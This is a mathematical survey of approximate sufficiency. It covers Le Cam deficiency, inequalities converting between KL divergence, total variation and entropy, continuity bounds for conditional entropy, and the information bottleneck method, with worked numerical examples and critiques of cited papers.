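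### Bits and decisions

Mariucci lists three accounts of what makes a statistic sufficient: one can rebuild the data from it, it gives the same posterior as the data under every prior, and it is as good as the data for every decision. The KL version of ε-sufficiency relaxes the posterior account, but under only one chosen prior. Deficiency relaxes the other two, and by the randomisation criterion both relaxations give the same number.

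Changing the prior can shrink the loss in bits, but it doesn't change the deficiency. B's reading is a noisy summary of A's, and under a fair prior it loses 0.141 bits about θ. If θ = 1 has prior probability 0.001, the loss is about 0.0008 bits, but the deficiency is still 0.05. In a more extreme case, θ can be any positive whole number and the data reveal it exactly, but T gives the value only up to 20 and is otherwise "more than 20". If θ = k has prior probability 2^(−k), T loses about 0.000002 bits. Its deficiency is 1, the largest possible, because infinitely many values of θ give the same output, "more than 20".

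Having more bits doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Two independent readings from B carry 0.599 bits about a fair θ, against 0.531 for one reading from A. But B's readings are no help when they disagree, so the best guess from the pair is still wrong with probability 0.15. The pair's deficiency with respect to A is 0.05, the same as for a single reading from B. Someone who chose by counting bits would take the pair and then guess wrongly 50% more often than with A. With three readings from B, a majority vote is wrong with probability 0.061, and adding some noise to the vote reproduces A exactly.

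Mutual information is easier to compute than deficiency. For finite experiments, it is a sum over a table of probabilities, while deficiency requires solving a linear programme whose unknowns are the entries of the kernel. For infinite experiments, Mariucci notes that exact values of the deficiency are rare. The usual approach is to bound it, since any kernel gives an upper bound and any decision problem gives a lower bound. Checking a claimed value is therefore often easier than finding it.

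### Known bounds for standard models

If two experiments have the same sample space, Δ(E,F) is at most the largest value of TV(P_θ, Q_θ), because one possible kernel leaves the data unchanged. Most published bounds come from transforming the data into a common space and then applying this inequality.

*On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) works out what m additional observations are worth to someone who already has n. *A precise local limit theorem for the multinomial distribution and some applications* (Ouimet, 2020) compares counts in several categories with normal variables that have the same means and covariances. *The Le Cam distance between density estimation, Poisson processes and Gaussian white noise* (Ray and Schmidt-Hieber, 2018) compares a sample from an unknown density f with a recording of the curve 2√f whose noise shrinks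 like 1/√n. The table gives their main results, with ln for the natural logarithm.

| Experiments | Le Cam distance | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| n and n + m normal observations in d dimensions, unknown mean | at most √((d/4)(m/n − ln(1 + m/n))) | known covariance | Axelrod and colleagues |
| the same, unknown covariance | at most 2md/n | known mean, n at least 4m and 4d | Axelrod and colleagues |
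| the same, unknown mean and covariance | at most 3md/(n − 1) | n at least 4m and 4d | Axelrod and colleagues |
| counts from N draws in d + 1 categories, and normal variables | at most of order d/√N | large N, limited ratio of largest to smallest probability | Ouimet |
| n draws from a density, and the noisy recording | of order n^(−(2β−1)/(4β+2)) | smoothness β above 1/2 and at most 1, density bounded away from zero | Ray and Schmidt-Hieber |

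In the normal case with a known covariance, discarding m of n + m observations reproduces the experiment with n observations exactly. To go the other way, Axelrod and colleagues take the average of the n observations, treat it as the average of n + m, and draw n + m new observations that have this average. The average is sufficient in both experiments, so the only error is that an average of n observations varies slightly more than an average of n + m. With 1,000 observations in 100 dimensions, the bound on this error is 0.035 for 10 more observations and 0.34 for 100 more. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the 10 additional observations can therefore reduce the risk by at most 0.035.

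Imitating one more observation also takes only about √d observations, whereas learning the distribution to a small total variation error takes a number proportional to d. It matters that the new sample does not contain the old one, because keeping the original observations and adding invented ones fails when n is much smaller than d/log d.

Counts are whole numbers but normal variables are continuous, so Ouimet adds uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2 to each count. Rounding to the nearest whole number recovers the count. Since rounding can't increase total variation, one bound on the distance between the noisy counts and the normal variables covers converting counts to normal variables and the reverse. The result removes a logarithmic factor from a bound that Carter published in 2002. *On the Le Cam distance between Poisson and Gaussian experiments* (2020) gives the same kind of bound for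 Poisson counts, and *A refined continuity correction for the negative binomial distribution* (2021) gives one for negative binomial counts. There are also versions for multivariate hypergeometric and negative multinomial counts.

An "order of" result leaves a constant unspecified, so we can't use it to certify that the distance is below 0.05 for a particular N, but it does show how quickly more data helps. When β = 1, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber's rate is n^(−1/6), so reducing the distance tenfold takes a million times as many observations. They proved lower bounds at the same rate, so no kernel can achieve a faster one. Explicit upper bounds already existed, but earlier work on lower bounds had shown only that the distance does not go to zero in some cases. The rate is slower for densities that come close to zero. For exact deficiencies in some models with finitely many parameters, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber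 refer to a book by Torgersen.

### Deficiency as a standard for approximate computation

*Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (Akdemir, 2025) proposes deficiency as a standard for algorithms that give approximate answers. It is a single-author preprint from December 2025, with no journal or peer review listed. Its computational deficiency follows Le Cam's formula but allows only kernels that a computer can run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The definition is reasonable, and errors still add over any fixed number of steps because a sequence of efficient kernels is also efficient. The idea also has precedents in polynomial-time reductions between statistical models, which researchers use to show that some statistical problems are computationally hard. Axelrod and colleagues describe a decade of work on these reductions.

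The preprint centers on a class of problems called LeCam-P, meant to contain those that are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve well enough for decisions. The definition fails because it reverses the arguments of the deficiency, requiring that the algorithm's output can be simulated from the exact solution. An algorithm that always prints the same answer meets this requirement, since a constant output can be simulated from anything, so every problem belongs to the class.

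Exchanging the arguments causes a different problem, because the algorithm must then imitate a target that puts all its probability on the optimal solution. The error is the probability of returning anything else. In Akdemir's motivating example, a delivery route within 0.1 per cent of the shortest would be treated as no better than a much longer one, because deficiency covers every bounded loss, including one that is at its maximum for every route but the shortest.

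Two of the supporting results are also wrong. One is that δ(E,F) is at least 1 − √(I_F/I_E) when F has less Fisher information than E. (Fisher information measures how sharply the data respond to small changes in θ.) If E and F are normal readings of θ with standard deviations 1 and 2, this bound is 0.5, but adding noise turns E into F with no error, as the preprint later notes. Exchanging the arguments doesn't help here either, because using F's reading unchanged imitates E to within 0.323, so δ(F,E) is also below 0.5. The other result is that, when θ has two values, the deficiency is at most half the difference between TV(P₀,P₁) and TV(Q₀,Q₁). For instruments A and C this upper bound is 0.05, but δ(A,C) is 0.07.

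A workable version would allow only loss functions under which a nearly optimal answer incurs nearly the same loss as the best one. Akdemir's procedure for certifying a learned representation starts by choosing a class of decisions, then uses held-out data to estimate the largest difference in risk. But the preprint leaves open how large the sampling error in that estimate is, so the procedure can't yet certify a bound.

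## Converting one kind of error into another

A proof often starts with an error bound in one measure and needs a bound in another. For example, we may know how many bits a summary loses and want to limit how often decisions based on it go wrong. Total variation is at most a constant times the square root of KL divergence. Converting from total variation back to KL divergence requires either a lower limit on probabilities or a finite number of values. Below, t is the total variation distance between P and Q.

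### From KL divergence to total variation

Pinsker's inequality states that

t ≤ √(D(P||Q)/2),

with D in nats. If D is in bits, the right-hand side is √(0.347 D). Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality holds for either order of the divergence.

*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) includes a short proof that the KL divergence of P from Q is at least 2t², where t is their total variation distance. Let S be the set of outcomes more likely under P than under Q, so that P(S) − Q(S) = t. Recording only whether S happened turns P and Q into two coins with biases a = P(S) and b = Q(S), and this cannot increase the KL divergence. As a function of a, the divergence between the coins is zero with zero slope at a = b, and its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4. The divergence between the coins is therefore at least 2(a − b)² = 2t², and the divergence of P from Q is at least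 as large.

The square root in Pinsker's bound is unavoidable. A coin with bias 0.6 has a divergence of 0.0201 nats from a fair coin. Pinsker's bound on the distance between them is 0.1003, and the true distance is 0.1. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) proves that Pinsker's constant cannot be improved at small distances from any balanced distribution, such as one in which some event has probability 1/2. So proving t ≤ 0.01 with Pinsker's bound requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats.

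By Pinsker's inequality, if I(X;Z|Y) is ε nats, P is within √(ε/2) of a distribution in which X and Z are exactly independent given Y. In the earlier example of two readings with a common cause of error, the slack was 0.0073 bits, or 0.0051 nats, so the bound is 0.050. The true distance is 0.02.

At 2 nats Pinsker's bound reaches 1, which is true of any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives information there:

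t ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

The proof bounds the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all outcomes from both sides. The sum is at least e^(−D/2) by Jensen's inequality, and at most √((1 − t)(1 + t)) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) sums to 1 − t and the larger to 1 + t. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends this bound as more useful than Pinsker's, since it is never vacuous and is worse by at most a factor of √2. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter up to 1.594 nats. At 10 bits of divergence, Bretagnolle–Huber gives t ≤ 0.9995, so the two error probabilities of any test between P and Q add up to at least 0.0005.

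### From total variation to KL divergence

No general bound exists in this direction. If P gives probability 0.01 to an outcome that is impossible under Q, and the two are otherwise proportional, then t is 0.01 and D(P||Q) is infinite. Making 0.01 smaller doesn't help. A bound becomes possible once Q has a smallest probability q greater than zero. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, proved that

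D(P||Q) ≤ log(1 + 2t²/q).

Their formula has |P − Q|²/(2q) in place of 2t²/q, because they measure total variation on a scale from 0 to 2. The proof uses the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). By Jensen's inequality, D is at most the logarithm of 1 plus this sum. The sum is at most 2t²/q, because the absolute differences add up to 2t and none exceeds t.

With t = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the bound is 0.0058 bits. If Q is uniform on 2^20 values, however, it is 7.7 bits. A second bound of Sason and Verdú does much better here. It uses the largest value M of the ratio P(x)/Q(x):

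D(P||Q) ≤ t log M/(1 − 1/M).

This follows because D is the average of r log r under Q, where r is the ratio. The curve r log r is at or below zero for r up to 1, and between 1 and M it lies below the line joining its endpoints. The average amount by which r exceeds 1, counted as zero where it doesn't, is exactly t. Since M can't exceed 1/q, the bound is at most about t log(1/q), or 0.20 bits for the uniform Q. Such results are called "reverse Pinsker inequalities", and *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Binette, 2018) gives optimal versions for upper and lower limits on the ratio.

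If Q can be chosen freely in a proof, mixing it with a uniform distribution on d values, with weights 1 − λ and λ, gives the required lower limit. This changes Q by at most λ in total variation and keeps the ratio at most d/λ. With t = λ = 0.01 and 2^20 values, the divergence from P to the mixture is at most 0.53 bits. However, the mixture may lose properties that Q had, such as conditional independence.

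### From probability of error to conditional entropy

Fano's inequality is H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log(m − 1), where X takes m values and is guessed from Y with error probability e. To prove it, consider a flag that marks whether the guess is wrong. The flag has entropy h(e). If the guess is right, X is known. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, m − 1 values remain, and these carry at most log(m − 1) bits. Adding the flag's entropy to the average remaining uncertainty gives the bound.

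The opposite conversion doesn't depend on the number of values. The most likely value of a variable with entropy H has probability at least 2^(−H), because H is the average of log(1/p(x)) and an average is at least as large as its smallest term. Averaging over Y shows that the best guess of X is wrong with probability at most 1 − 2^(−H(X|Y)). The coin medians have a conditional entropy of 0.058 bits, so someone who sees the second batch can guess the first median and be wrong at most 4 per cent of the time.

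### How far entropy can move

A continuity bound limits the change in an entropy when the distribution changes by t. For a variable with d values, the sharp form is

|H(P) − H(Q)| ≤ t log(d − 1) + h(t) for t ≤ 1 − 1/d,

and log d for larger t. It usually bears the names of Fannes, who published the first such bound for quantum states, and Audenaert. Winter (2015), in *Tight uniform continuity bounds for quantum entropies*, traces the sharp form to Petz, who credited Csiszár with the classical case, and notes that the classical case seems to have first appeared in a paper by Zhang.

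The proof combines Fano's inequality with a coupling, which is a way of generating X from P and Y from Q together. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, writes out the construction. With probability 1 − t, draw one value with probability proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), and give it to both variables. Otherwise draw X from the excess of P over Q and Y from the excess of Q over P. Each variable then has the right distribution, and X differs from Y with probability t. Therefore

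H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X,Y) − H(Y) = H(X|Y) ≤ t log(d − 1) + h(t).

Swapping the variables bounds the difference in the other direction. As with Fano's inequality, an upper bound on t can replace t only if that upper bound is at most 1 − 1/d.

For t = 0.01 and d = 2^20 values (about a million), the first term is 0.200 bits and the second is 0.081, so entropy can change by at most 0.28 bits. The change is exactly this large if the variable is always 0 under Q, while under P it is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other values. Then H(Q) is zero and H(P) is 0.28 bits. The same construction attains the bound for every d and every t in the range, so removing the log(d − 1) term requires information about P and Q beyond t.

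Knowing how the change is spread can tighten the bound. If no single probability changes by more than s, Sason replaces log(d − 1) with log(ds/t − 1). If s is one in a million, this lowers the bound from 0.28 bits to 0.15. *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities* (2023) makes this refinement exact for every ratio of t to s. If the values are strings, the number of symbols that change also matters. *The Quantum Wasserstein Distance of Order 1* (2020) gives the bound n h(W/n) + W log(k − 1) for strings of n symbols from an alphabet of k, where W is the average number of positions that differ under the best coupling. For 20-bit strings with W = 0.01, this is 0.12 bits. If the rare changes scramble the whole string, W is about 0.1 and the bound is 0.91 bits, which is worse than the ordinary bound of 0.28.

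On an infinite alphabet, total variation alone doesn't bound the difference in entropy. Let X be 0 with probability 1 − t and otherwise equally likely to be any of 2^k other values, with k = 1/t². Its total variation distance from a variable that is always 0 is t, but its entropy is at least tk = 1/t bits. As t falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the entropy rises from over 100 bits to over 1,000. The KL divergence of the constant distribution from that of X is log(1/(1 − t)), which also goes to zero, so a small divergence in this direction doesn't bound the difference either. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) cites Ho and Yeung's general result that Shannon's measures on infinite alphabets are not continuous with respect to total variation, KL divergence or chi-squared divergence.

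An extra condition can restore continuity. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) proves a tight bound for variables with a limited mean. For example, if a variable is always 0 and its distribution changes by t = 0.01, its entropy rises by at most 0.26 bits, provided it remains a non-negative whole number with a mean of at most 1,000. This is because limiting the mean also limits how much entropy the rare values can have. *Optimal continuity bound for the von Neumann entropy under energy constraints* (2024) extends the result to other constraints and derives an optimal Fano-type inequality for infinite alphabets.

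### Conditional entropy

Writing H(X|Y) as H(X,Y) − H(Y) and applying the bound to each term gives a poor result, because the number of values of Y enters twice. If X and Y each have 2^20 values, the total at t = 0.01 is 0.76 bits. Alicki and Fannes showed in 2004 that the number of values of Y need not enter at all, and Winter improved their bound. For classical variables, with d the number of values of X, it reads

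|H(X|Y)_P − H(X|Y)_Q| ≤ t log d + (1 + t) h(t/(1 + t)).

The method is to mix P and Q towards a common distribution. Let Δ be the excess of P over Q, scaled to sum to 1, and Δ′ the excess of Q over P. Then (Q + tΔ)/(1 + t) and (P + tΔ′)/(1 + t) are the same distribution. Conditional entropy is concave, so the conditional entropy of a mixture is at least the average of those of its parts. It exceeds that average by at most the entropy of the mixing weights, h(t/(1 + t)). Applying the lower limit to one mixture and the upper limit to the other gives

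H(X|Y)_Q − H(X|Y)_P ≤ t(H(X|Y)_Δ′ − H(X|Y)_Δ) + (1 + t) h(t/(1 + t)),

and the difference in brackets is at most log d.

Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, then proved the sharp classical bound, t log(d − 1) + h(t) for t ≤ 1 − 1/d. This is the same formula as for ordinary entropy, and it doesn't depend on the number of values of Y. It barely improves on Winter's bound at t = 0.01 with d = 2^20, but for a single bit at t = 0.1 it gives 0.469 bits, compared with Winter's 0.583.

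*Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy* (Berta, Costa Rico and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of the sharp classical bound that is short enough to check by hand. Let R be Q with noise added, so that with probability t, X changes to one of its other d − 1 values at random, while Y stays the same. For every value of Y, R then gives each value of X a probability between t/(d − 1) and 1 − t. The proof compares averages of the score log(1/R(x|y)).

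- Under P, the average score is at least H(X|Y)_P, because KL divergence is never negative.
- The average under P exceeds the average under Q by at most t times the range of the score, which is log((d − 1)(1 − t)/t).
- Under Q, the average exceeds H(X|Y)_Q by at most log(1/(1 − t)), because R(x|y) is at least (1 − t)Q(x|y).

Adding the last two amounts gives t log(d − 1) + h(t). Alhejji and Smith assumed that Y has finitely many values and left the infinite case open. The three steps above also work when Y has infinitely many values, provided R is uniform over X wherever Q(y) is zero.

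The proof also gives a tighter bound on how far H(X|Y)_P can exceed H(X|Y)_Q. If no value of X has a conditional probability above c under Q, then K = cd can replace d in that bound. With 2^20 values and c = 2^(−10), the excess is at most 0.18 bits at t = 0.01. *Semicontinuity bounds for the von Neumann entropy and partial majorization* (2025) also gives better one-sided bounds when more is known about one of the two distributions.

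Quantum conditional entropy can be negative, and its sharp bound, t log(d² − 1) + h(t) for t ≤ 1 − 1/d², has d² where the classical bound has d. Wilde conjectured this bound. In 2024, *Continuity of entropies via integral representations* and *Continuity bounds for quantum entropies arising from a fundamental entropic inequality* each proved it for states that agree on the conditioning system. Berta and colleagues removed that restriction in July 2026, and they credit ChatGPT 5.6 Sol with help on the key idea. Among related work, *Sharp Continuity of Petz and Sandwiched Rényi Conditional Entropies* (2026) treats Rényi entropies, and *Fully quantum fidelity-based entropic continuity bounds* (2026) measures the change in the state by fidelity.

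### Conditional mutual information

Since I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Z), applying the sharp bound to both terms limits its change to 2t log(d − 1) + 2h(t). Here d is the number of values of X or of Z, whichever is smaller. For large d, Winter's mixing argument does better. It uses the same Δ and Δ′ for both conditional entropies, so the change in I(X;Z|Y) differs from t times the difference between its values at Δ′ and Δ by at most 2(1 + t)h(t/(1 + t)). *Tight continuity bounds for the quantum conditional mutual information* (2015) proves this in the quantum setting, where the difference can be as large as 2 log d. For classical variables, conditional mutual information lies between 0 and log d, which gives

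|I(X;Z|Y)_P − I(X;Z|Y)_Q| ≤ t log d + 2(1 + t) h(t/(1 + t)).

At t = 0.01 with 2^20 values, this bound is 0.36 bits, compared with 0.56 from the two sharp bounds. The largest possible change is at least 0.28 bits. For example, let X have the earlier distribution that is 0 with probability 0.99, let Z be a copy of X, and let Y be constant. Then (X, Z) is within 0.01 of a constant pair, which has no mutual information, while I(X;Z|Y) = H(X), which is about 0.28 bits.

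Recent papers often use a cruder method, expanding the quantity into plain entropies. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) bounds mutual information using three entropies, which gives 1.04 bits in this example. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) expands conditional mutual information into four, which gives 1.92 bits if Y also has 2^20 values. That paper also replaces t in the sharp formula with the sum of absolute differences, which is 2t. The result still holds within the stated range, but the bound in the example grows to 3.77 bits. The looseness is harmless if a proof needs only continuity, as in that paper, but not if someone needs a numerical bound.

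These bounds also make the reversed divergence D(Q||P) usable, where X and Z are independent given Y under Q. If D(Q||P) is small, then t is small by Pinsker's inequality, and a small t limits I(X;Z|Y) under P. The second step introduces a factor of log d.

### Rebuilding data from a summary

Suppose a statistic T loses ε nats of information about θ, so that I(θ;X|T) = ε under some prior. Let X′ be a substitute drawn from the distribution of X given T, ignoring θ. The KL divergence of the true joint distribution of θ, X and T from the one with X′ in place of X is ε. By Pinsker's inequality, the pairs (θ,X) and (θ,X′) are within √(ε/2) in total variation. Both pairs have the same distribution of θ, so this distance is the reconstruction error at each θ, averaged over the prior.

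In the earlier example of two readings with error rates 0.1 and 0.11, keeping only the sum loses 0.0004 bits, or 0.00027 nats. The average reconstruction error is 0.005, and the bound on it is 0.012. At a θ with prior probability w, the error is at most √(ε/(2w)), so the resulting bound on the deficiency is useful only if no θ has too small a prior probability.

For the way back, suppose some kernel turns T into a substitute X′ with an average error of t. Processing T can't add information about θ, so the loss is at most

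I(θ;X) − I(θ;X′) = H(θ|X′) − H(θ|X) ≤ t log(d − 1) + h(t),

where d is the number of values of θ. The number of possible data sets doesn't matter. With 2^20 parameter values and t = 0.01, T may lose up to 0.28 bits. A loss nearly as large does occur. If θ is uniform, the data reveal it, and T is a copy of θ that goes blank one time in a hundred, then guessing on the blanks gives an error of just under 0.01, and T loses 0.20 bits.

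Converting an information loss into a reconstruction error and back gives a much looser bound. A loss of 0.0002 nats (0.0003 bits) guarantees a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, but an error of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.28 bits, almost a thousand times the original figure. A proof should therefore use one measure for as long as possible and convert only once.

In the table, t is total variation distance, h is the binary entropy, and logarithms are to base 2 except where the table gives nats.

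| Known | Wanted | Bound | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence D in nats, either order | total variation | √(D/2) | informative below 2 nats |
| KL divergence D in nats, either order | total variation | √(1 − e^(−D)) | none; better than the row above from 1.594 nats |
| total variation t | KL divergence of P from Q | log(1 + 2t²/q) | q is the smallest probability under Q |
| total variation t | KL divergence of P from Q | t log M/(1 − 1/M) | M is the largest ratio of P to Q, above 1 |
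| error probability e | conditional entropy | h(e) + e log(m − 1) | m values; any upper limit used for e is at most 1 − 1/m |
| conditional entropy H | error probability of the best guess | 1 − 2^(−H) | none |
| total variation t | change in entropy or conditional entropy of X | t log(d − 1) + h(t) | X has d values; t at most 1 − 1/d |
| total variation t | change in conditional mutual information of X and Z | t log d + 2(1 + t) h(t/(1 + t)) | X or Z has d values |
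| information loss ε in nats | average reconstruction error | √(ε/2) | same prior for both |
| average reconstruction error t | information loss | t log(d − 1) + h(t) | θ has d values; t at most 1 − 1/d |

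## Choosing a smaller summary that is nearly sufficient

A minimal sufficient statistic can take more memory than its information is worth, as in the case of the two readings with error rates of 0.1 and 0.11. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this trade into an optimisation problem. Given the joint distribution of data X and a target Y, they choose a kernel p(t|x) that produces a summary T from X and minimises

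I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β is a positive number that the user sets. Since T depends only on X, the three variables form a Markov chain Y → X → T.

### The price of slack

The slack in the claim that T is sufficient for Y is, as before, the information that T loses:

I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y).

I(X;Y) doesn't depend on T, so the bottleneck minimises I(X;T) + β I(X;Y|T), where β is the weight on the slack, I(X;Y|T). Keeping another bit about X is worthwhile only if it reduces the slack by more than 1/β bits. For β up to 1, a constant summary is optimal, because by the data-processing inequality T can't contain more information about Y than about X.

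As β grows, the optimum approaches the minimal sufficient statistic. Let S group the values of X that give the same distribution of Y. S has no slack and I(X;S) = H(S), so the optimal T satisfies I(X;T) + β I(X;Y|T) ≤ H(S), and its slack is at most H(S)/β. Any summary T with no slack has p(y|x) = p(y|t) whenever x and t can occur together, so T determines S and I(X;T) is at least H(S). The philosopher Wesley Salmon called this grouping the statistical relevance basis, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) explain its connection to the bottleneck in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*.

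According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the justification for measuring the size of T by I(X;T) came only later, from source coding. In that setting, an encoder compresses a long sequence of independent observations. For each observation, a decoder gives a probability distribution for Y, and its loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true value. About I(X;T) bits per observation are enough for an average loss of H(Y|T). The lowest possible average loss is H(Y|X), and the difference between the two is exactly the slack.

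### The trade-off for a noisy bit

In the noisy-bit example with q = 0.1, Y carries 0.531 bits about X. If T is X flipped with probability 0.05, then I(X;T) = 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits. T differs from Y with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, so I(T;Y) = 1 − h(0.14) = 0.416 bits. The slack is 0.531 − 0.416 = 0.115 bits.

No other summary with 0.714 bits about X retains more information about Y. Each value of T leaves some uncertainty about X and a corresponding uncertainty about Y. Wyner and Ziv proved that, for a noisy bit, the entropy of Y is a convex function of the entropy of X. By Jensen's inequality, a summary that leaves X more uncertain for some values of T than for others can't retain more information about Y than one that has the same information about X but leaves it equally uncertain for every value.

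The trade-off curve gives the largest possible I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). Its slope is 1/β at the point that β selects. For the noisy bit, varying the flip rate of T traces the whole curve.

| Flip rate of T | Bits about X | Bits about Y | Slack in bits | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | limit of large β |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.025 | 2.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.115 | 2.03 |
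| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 | 1.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.358 | 1.66 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | at most 1.56 |

Such curves have a slope of at most 1 at the origin, because I(T;Y) never exceeds I(X;T), so Tishby and colleagues are wrong to write that the slope there is infinite. For the noisy bit it is 0.64, so the best summary is constant until β reaches 1/0.64 = 1.5625.

### The equations and the algorithm

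To find the best kernel, let r(t) be any distribution over summaries and v(y|t) any decoder, meaning a rule that predicts Y from T. Consider

Σ p(x) p(t|x) [log (p(t|x)/r(t)) + β D(p(Y|x)||v(Y|t))],

with the sum over x and t. For a fixed kernel, this is smallest when r and v are the true p(t) and p(y|t), and it then equals I(X;T) + β I(X;Y|T). Any other choice adds a KL divergence. For fixed r and v, the terms for each x equal a constant plus the divergence of p(t|x) from a distribution proportional to r(t) 2^(−βD), where D is the divergence in the second term. The best kernel is that distribution. An optimal summary therefore satisfies three equations at once:

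p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−β D(p(Y|x)||p(Y|t))) / Z(x),

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x),

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t).

Both sums are over x, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and D is in bits. Each x tends to map to a summary that gives predictions of Y similar to those made from x itself.

The algorithm starts from some kernel and applies the equations in turn. (In Tishby and colleagues' update rule, the last sum is over y, a misprint for x.) For the noisy bit at β = 2.03, a starting flip rate of 0.3 falls to 0.254, then 0.206, and reaches 0.052 after ten rounds.

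No update can increase the objective I(X;T) + β I(X;Y|T), so its values converge, but not necessarily to the minimum. If the flip rate starts at 0.5, every value of T gives the same prediction and the updates change nothing. At β = 2.03, the objective then stays at 1.077 bits, while the minimum is 0.947 bits.

A small disturbance moves the algorithm away from that point, but it can also get stuck at true local optima. Suppose X is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, Y equals X, and T is a single bit. Recording whether X is 1 keeps one bit of information, while recording whether X is 3 keeps only 0.08 bits. Both are local optima for every β above 1, and the algorithm never leaves either.

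Tishby and colleagues suggest starting with a small β and raising it gradually. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, report that the starting point didn't seem to matter in practice. They also point out that once a value of T has probability zero, its probability stays at zero, so they start with as many values of T as X has.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) extends the information bottleneck to general decision problems. Its objective never increases from one round to the next, but convergence to the global minimum remains unproven because the problem isn't convex. In *Conditions for Global Optimality in Quantum Arimoto–Blahut Algorithms*, Liu and Hayashi (2026) warn that a falling objective and stable numbers don't prove optimality in this family of algorithms. Their test for a global optimum requires a convex objective, so it doesn't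 cover the full bottleneck.

The problem becomes convex when the decoder p(y|t) is fixed. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) gives a stopping rule for problems of that form. If no summary's probability rose by more than a fraction ε in the last round, the objective is within λ log(1 + ε) of its minimum, where λ is the weight on mutual information. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.014 bits. This minimum is for the fixed decoder, and a different decoder might allow a much better summary.

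Special structure can also reduce the computation. For a Markov chain that converges to a stationary distribution, *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (2026) approximates the solution to the information bottleneck problem by solving it for that distribution. The error falls exponentially with time.

Often it's enough to round p(Y|x) to a coarse grid and keep the rounded version as T, without finding the optimum. Any decoder gives an upper bound on the slack, so the slack is at most the average divergence of p(Y|x) from its rounded version. In the example of two readings, rounding posterior probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 to 0.5 gives the sum of the readings, which has a slack of 0.0004 bits.

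### When the target is a function of the data

Many targets are functions of the data, such as the digit that an image shows. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that β then gives almost no control over the result. I(T;Y) can't exceed I(X;T) or H(Y). A summary that copies Y with probability a and is otherwise blank has aH(Y) bits about X and the same number about Y. The curve of maximum I(T;Y) against I(X;T) therefore rises with slope 1 to a corner at H(Y), then stays flat. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) also gives an explicit formula for this shape.

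For every β above 1 the optimum is the corner, and for every β below 1 it is a constant summary. At β = 1 all the points on the slope tie, so no value of β singles out a summary with, say, half a bit of slack. Kolchinsky and colleagues replace I(X;T) with its square. In the notation used here (their β is the reciprocal), they minimise I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y). Each β up to 2H(Y) then selects a different point on the slope, the one where I(X;T) = β/2.

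They tested both versions on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The original objective gave only three points on the curve, while the squared one produced ten, six, three or one clusters of images, depending on β. But the clusters weren't meaningful. One solution put eight of the ten digits together, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. The theory gives no reason to expect meaningful clusters, because a summary that sometimes copies the digit and is otherwise blank can match any sensible grouping on both axes of the curve. Finding a useful grouping requires a further criterion.

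These problems remain when Y is only close to a function of X. If Y is within ε of such a function, all the optima lie within a distance of order ε log(1/ε) of the corner.

If a neural network classifies its training data without error, then by Fano's inequality H(Y|T) is zero for every layer T through which the information passes. Each layer is therefore exactly sufficient for the label on those data. Later layers can hold less information about X, but they can't do so by discarding information about Y, contrary to what Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested.

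### Summaries without randomness

The flipped copy of X in the noisy-bit example carries 0.714 bits about X, but storing a single copy still takes a full bit. Strouse and Schwab therefore charge for the entropy of the summary, and minimise

H(T) − β I(T;Y).

Since H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T|X), the objective now also penalizes randomness in the summary. Their algorithm assigns each x to the t that maximizes log p(t) − β D(p(Y|x)||p(Y|t)), which favours values of t that are already common. In their tests on synthetic data, it needed considerably less computation than the original.

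Strouse and Schwab derived this rule as a limit of random kernels and left open whether the limit solves the new problem. Some optimal summary is always a function of X, because H(T) is concave in the kernel and I(T;Y) is convex in it, which makes the objective concave. The objective therefore reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of kernels, and the corners are the kernels without randomness. For the noisy bit, this leaves two candidates, keeping X or keeping nothing, and the choice switches at β = 1/0.531 = 1.88.

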